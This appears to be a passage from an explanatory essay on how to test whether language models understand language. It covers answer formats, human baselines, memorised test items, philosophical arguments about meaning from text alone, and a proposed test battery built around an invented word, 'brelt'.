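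On a number puzzle, smaller models also showed a larger gap between choosing an answer from a list and writing one. This result is less convincing because a model that can't solve the puzzle will sometimes pick the right option by luck but almost never write the right answer by luck. Weak models would therefore do better with a list even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because a model that guesses scores 50% either way.

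A list of answers to choose from can also make a task harder. The models that West and colleagues tested often wrote better answers than they chose, and Hu and Frank suggest this may be because some wrong options were very subtle. An experimenter should use the least demanding format to find out whether a model has any trace of an ability, and ask questions the way users will to find out whether they can rely on the model.

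Whether a model passes also depends on how much computation it can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the experimenter allows. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something is "too big". After a few repetitions Huginn favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf conclude that it had the ability all along. It is just as accurate to say that Huginn can solve the problem only with more processing.

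If researchers could blame every failure on the test, no failure would count as evidence. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two conditions for blaming the test. The test's extra demand must make performance worse, and it must be separate from the ability being tested. An experimenter can check the first condition by removing the demand and testing again. The second takes judgement, and the dispute over whether letter puzzles require counting depends on that judgement.

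Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, propose examining the activations behind a wrong answer, which can help explain the error. Their example is a verb that should be singular, but the method would also work if a model wrongly said that Ana's key was still in the box. If a probe decodes "key in box" from the activations, and changing them to "box empty" corrects the answer, the model had probably represented the situation wrongly. If the probe already decodes "box empty", the activations contained the correct information and something went wrong later.

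### Fair comparisons with people

Comparisons between models and people often give the two different amounts of help. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models matched or outperformed people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

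*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises a general remedy from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who proposes that experimenters put human limits on machines, put machine limits on humans, and adapt the task to whichever is taking it. For the stories about tidying a room, experimenters could adapt the task by letting people reread the text, as the models in effect can.

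Experimenters also have to judge an error the same way whether a person or a model makes it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses anthropofabulation, the tendency to judge other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. A researcher with this bias will attribute a person's grammatical mistake to distraction but treat a model's mistake as proof that it never learned the rule.

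Sometimes a benchmark's official answers differ from what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people judge items from nine benchmarks. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. One item was a comment that there was nothing wrong with discussing someone's art. The comment's official label was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

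A model that matched all the official answers on these benchmarks would be unlike most people. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance (scoring as well as people) from human-like performance (showing similar uncertainty and making similar mistakes). They deliberately chose benchmarks on subjective matters such as humour and morality, so the 69.7% is little evidence about questions with a definite answer, such as where Ana's key is.

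A human baseline is especially useful when an experimenter changes a task, because people can take both versions. For example, moving the gap in Lewis and Mitchell's grid of digits made the task harder for GPT-4 but not for people. But as Millière and Rathkopf point out, a step that is trivial for a person may not be for a model, so a human baseline can't show that a change was fair to the model.

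### Test items in the training data

Ying and colleagues point out that a language model may have trained on a false-belief test and its answers, whereas children come to the test having met people with mistaken beliefs. They add that psychologists have used 220 different tasks and measures to study theory of mind, so a model that passes tests based on one famous kind of story has shown only a small part of that ability.

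Memorised items can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Let a be the share of new items that a model gets right, and m the share of the published items whose answers it has memorised. On the published test, it gets all the memorised items right and a share a of the rest:

Score on published items = m + (1 − m) × a

Suppose an experimenter then alters every item so that the old answer is wrong, and the model still gives the old answer whenever it has memorised one:

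Score on altered items = (1 − m) × a

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's items by reasoning. It has also memorized the published answers to a random 30% of the items, and it repeats those answers even when an item has been altered to reverse the correct one. The model scores 72% on the published items and 42% on the altered ones, so the published test overstates its ability by 12 points and the altered test understates it by 18. Newly written items that need the same reasoning, but don't reverse a published answer, would give the right figure of 60%.

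Memorised answers can interfere in this way even when a model has learned a general method. Millière and Rathkopf describe small models that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The models developed a method that worked for any sum, but the answers they had memorised kept lowering their scores on new sums until further training removed those answers.

Memorisation also raises a more general doubt about whether passing any test shows understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a database of possible exchanges. It would give all the right answers without understanding anything. Millière and Buckner reply that language models don't work like this, because their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that is not in their training data. Block's machine is still a good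 reason to consider how a model reaches its answers as well as how many it gets right.

### Whether text alone can convey meaning

Some philosophers and linguists think that a perfect score on a fair test with new items would still not show understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning connects form with something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate:

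M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding e means working out i. The intent may concern an imaginary world, so the definition covers stories like Ana's. A model that trains only on text receives the expressions without the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that it therefore can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

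"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands linked by a telegraph cable. A clever octopus, O, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, although it has never seen anything they talk about. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this after similar messages. A is satisfied with the reply only because she supplies its meaning herself. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, O doesn't know what she is talking about and can't help.

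The story implies the testable prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually fail when it needs to say something useful about a new situation. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 about the bear, it failed in this way, replying, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later results count against the prediction, because a model that proves an open theorem is not repeating what someone said after a similar message. However, developers also train such models on human ratings and on answers that a program can check, and Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely on text prediction.

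The model trained on Othello moves is a closer match, since it received only strings of moves and still formed a usable representation of the board. This is good evidence against the claim that form never contains enough information about the situation it describes, at least for a small world with strict rules. It does not affect the claim that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. No text-only test could affect that claim, and the argument doesn't cover models that also train on pictures.

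Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing co-text, which is the surrounding text, from context in the full sense, which also includes the situation, the purpose of the conversation and the life that speakers share. He argues that language models process only co-text and therefore don't understand language, though he rejects the idea that they merely parrot it.

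Durt's main example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. The computer scientist Christopher Manning had argued that someone who has only heard that a shehnai is like an oboe knows part of the word's meaning, and that language models also learn meanings from such connections. Durt replies that the explanation helps only a person who already understands words like "oboe". People can build that understanding, he argues, because things and actions mean something to them before they learn any words.

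No test score could refute Durt's view. He accepts that co-text can make up for a great deal of missing context, so he would take a high score to show how much. Adding cameras and motors wouldn't change his mind either, because he thinks they would only give the model more co-text. Human senses also supply the brain with signals, so this last claim is hard to defend unless Durt explains why a person's signals connect with the world and a machine's can't.

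### Meaning as relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that a word's meaning depends mainly on what it refers to. People can reason about perpetual motion machines, which can't exist. They also know what a postage stamp is without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of glass or one larger than a house. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The concept is tied to other concepts and changes when they do. For example, once credit cards existed, people knew they could use one to buy stamps.

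According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a model has part of the meaning of "stamp" if its internal states for stamps, letters, payment and delivery are related in the right way. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model these relations because people's concepts shaped the text, just as scientists could work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They conclude that nobody can determine what a model means by looking at its training data, design or objective. Millière and Buckner likewise reject the inference that a model trained to predict words can do nothing else. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Piantadosi and Hill say the octopus has some of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

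This view depends more on test results than the others do. It gains support when a model that has learned only distances to an unnamed city can also name the local food. A model that defines a rhyme scheme and then breaks it is evidence against the view, as is one that learns who composed a piece of music but can't name the composer when asked. A single failure doesn't refute it, since Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models have part of the meaning.

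However, they require quite little for a model to have part of a meaning. They say that a model has acquired important pieces of the concept once it assigns a high probability to stamps being "affixed" to letters so that they can be delivered. A model that had learned only which words go together would do the same. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. By that standard, minimal pairs and two-hop questions are much better evidence than the probability of a familiar sentence.

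Some would reject even that evidence. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants that the theory applies most naturally to logical words like "and", whose meaning may come from the rules for using them in arguments. It still claims that "and" means nothing when a language model writes it, and a perfect score on a logic test would presumably not change that conclusion. Millière and Buckner add that Block's version of the theory required links to perception and action, which language models don't have in any straightforward sense.

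Millière and Buckner describe another reply to Bender and Koller, based on how names work. A person can refer to Valentina Tereshkova while knowing almost nothing about her, because other people have passed the name down from those who knew her. Some philosophers argue that a language model's use of the name can refer to her in the same way. If so, the name would refer to her even if the model got every question about her wrong. This may explain how a model's words can be about something, but it doesn't show that the model understands the situation it describes.

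### Understanding of a different kind

Another possibility is that models understand language, but differently from people. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) survey the dispute over whether models understand language and the physical and social situations it describes. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they conclude that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", and that a machine's understanding may differ from a person's.

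Millière and Rathkopf argue that what matters is how general a model's method is, not whether it resembles a human one. A model that adds numbers by a method no person uses can still add, if the method works for any numbers. A model that looks up memorised sums can't, because it has no way to handle new ones. The models in Tang and colleagues' study gathered the facts about a box when the question came instead of keeping a running record. On this view, that method doesn't count against them by itself, but its failure to keep track of a second pill in another box does.

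Kempt and Lavie apply the same idea to reasoning, arguing that a model that writes out steps and corrects itself as it goes is reasoning, even if it is only imitating how people think aloud. Better results with written steps support this view. Sudden failures on easy variations count against it, although Kempt and Lavie expect some of these failures because the models lack common sense. The steps themselves are weaker evidence than they look, because Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logic of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and some models did better after training on steps that made no sense.

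The main risk of this approach is that people can use "a different kind of understanding" to excuse any failure. The idea is testable only if its supporters say in advance which tasks a model with that kind of understanding should pass and which it should fail. Otherwise, someone can describe the same mistakes as either a lack of understanding or a different kind of it, and no result will favour one description over the other.

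### A test battery for an invented concept

Using several tasks to test one new concept makes it easier to tell what has gone wrong. Suppose an experimenter invents the word "brelt" for something a person gave away and later got back. She fine-tunes a model on documents that always put the word before its meaning, and on others that say the museum in Orlo, an invented town, accepts only brelts. Her rival explanation is that the model has learned the documents' wording, and answers questions about stories by checking whether the first person's name comes up again.

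| Task | Example | Pattern hypothesis | Concept hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define it | What is a brelt? | Right | Right |
| Classify a case | Ana gave Ben a ring as a present, and he returned it in May. Is it a brelt? | Wrong, because Ana's name comes up only once | Yes |
| Answer a minimal pair | Ana gave Ben a ring. Ben gave it to Cara. Cara gave Ana *the ring* / *a stamp*. Is the ring a brelt? | Yes to both | Yes, then no |
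| Produce a case | Write a story about a brelt without using "gave" or "back". | Often breaks the rule | Follows the rule |
| Recall the rule in reverse | What do you call something that a person gave away and later got back? | No better than guessing | Brelt |
| Combine it with another fact | Would the museum in Orlo accept the ring in each version of Ana's story? | The same answer for both | Yes, then no |

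The definition can't distinguish the hypotheses, but it is a useful control. A model that gets it wrong may never have learned the rule, and its other mistakes would then be weak evidence of whether it can apply a rule it knows. The experimenter should write down both columns of predictions before the test, because afterwards she could always think of a more elaborate pattern that fits the results.

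Scoring the two halves of a minimal pair together makes guessing much less effective. A model that guesses has a 50% chance on each half, so it gets both right 25% of the time:

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Its chance of getting ten pairs right in a row is about one in a million:

(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

A model that always answers "yes" also gets half the individual questions right, but never both questions in a pair. The selectivity score for the car wash questions detects such a model in a similar way.

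Demanding a perfect score would be too strict. A model that is right 95% of the time on each question, with independent errors, would get all ten pairs right only about 36% of the time. If the pass mark is eight pairs out of ten, that model passes about 93% of the time, and a guesser passes about once in 2,400 attempts. A pass therefore makes luck an unlikely explanation, but if all ten pairs follow the same plot, one shortcut could still solve them all. The experimenter should also vary how the ring changes hands and who ends up with it.

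The last two tasks are harder to interpret, because a model may have learned the rule and still be unable to retrieve it from its weights. The experimenter should therefore repeat the battery with the rule and the museum's policy in the prompt. If the model can answer the museum question only then, it can use the concept but has trouble with recall or with combining stored facts. The experimenter should also let the model write out its reasoning. If it still gives the same answer to both halves of most pairs with the rule in the prompt, poor recall is unlikely to be the cause.

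People should take the same tests after reading the same documents, with the same instructions and the same chance to look back. Many of them would probably forget the word "brelt" after a day, so a model that couldn't recall it would do no worse than they did. But if almost everyone could tell whether Ana had her ring back and the model could not, forgetting the word would not explain the difference.
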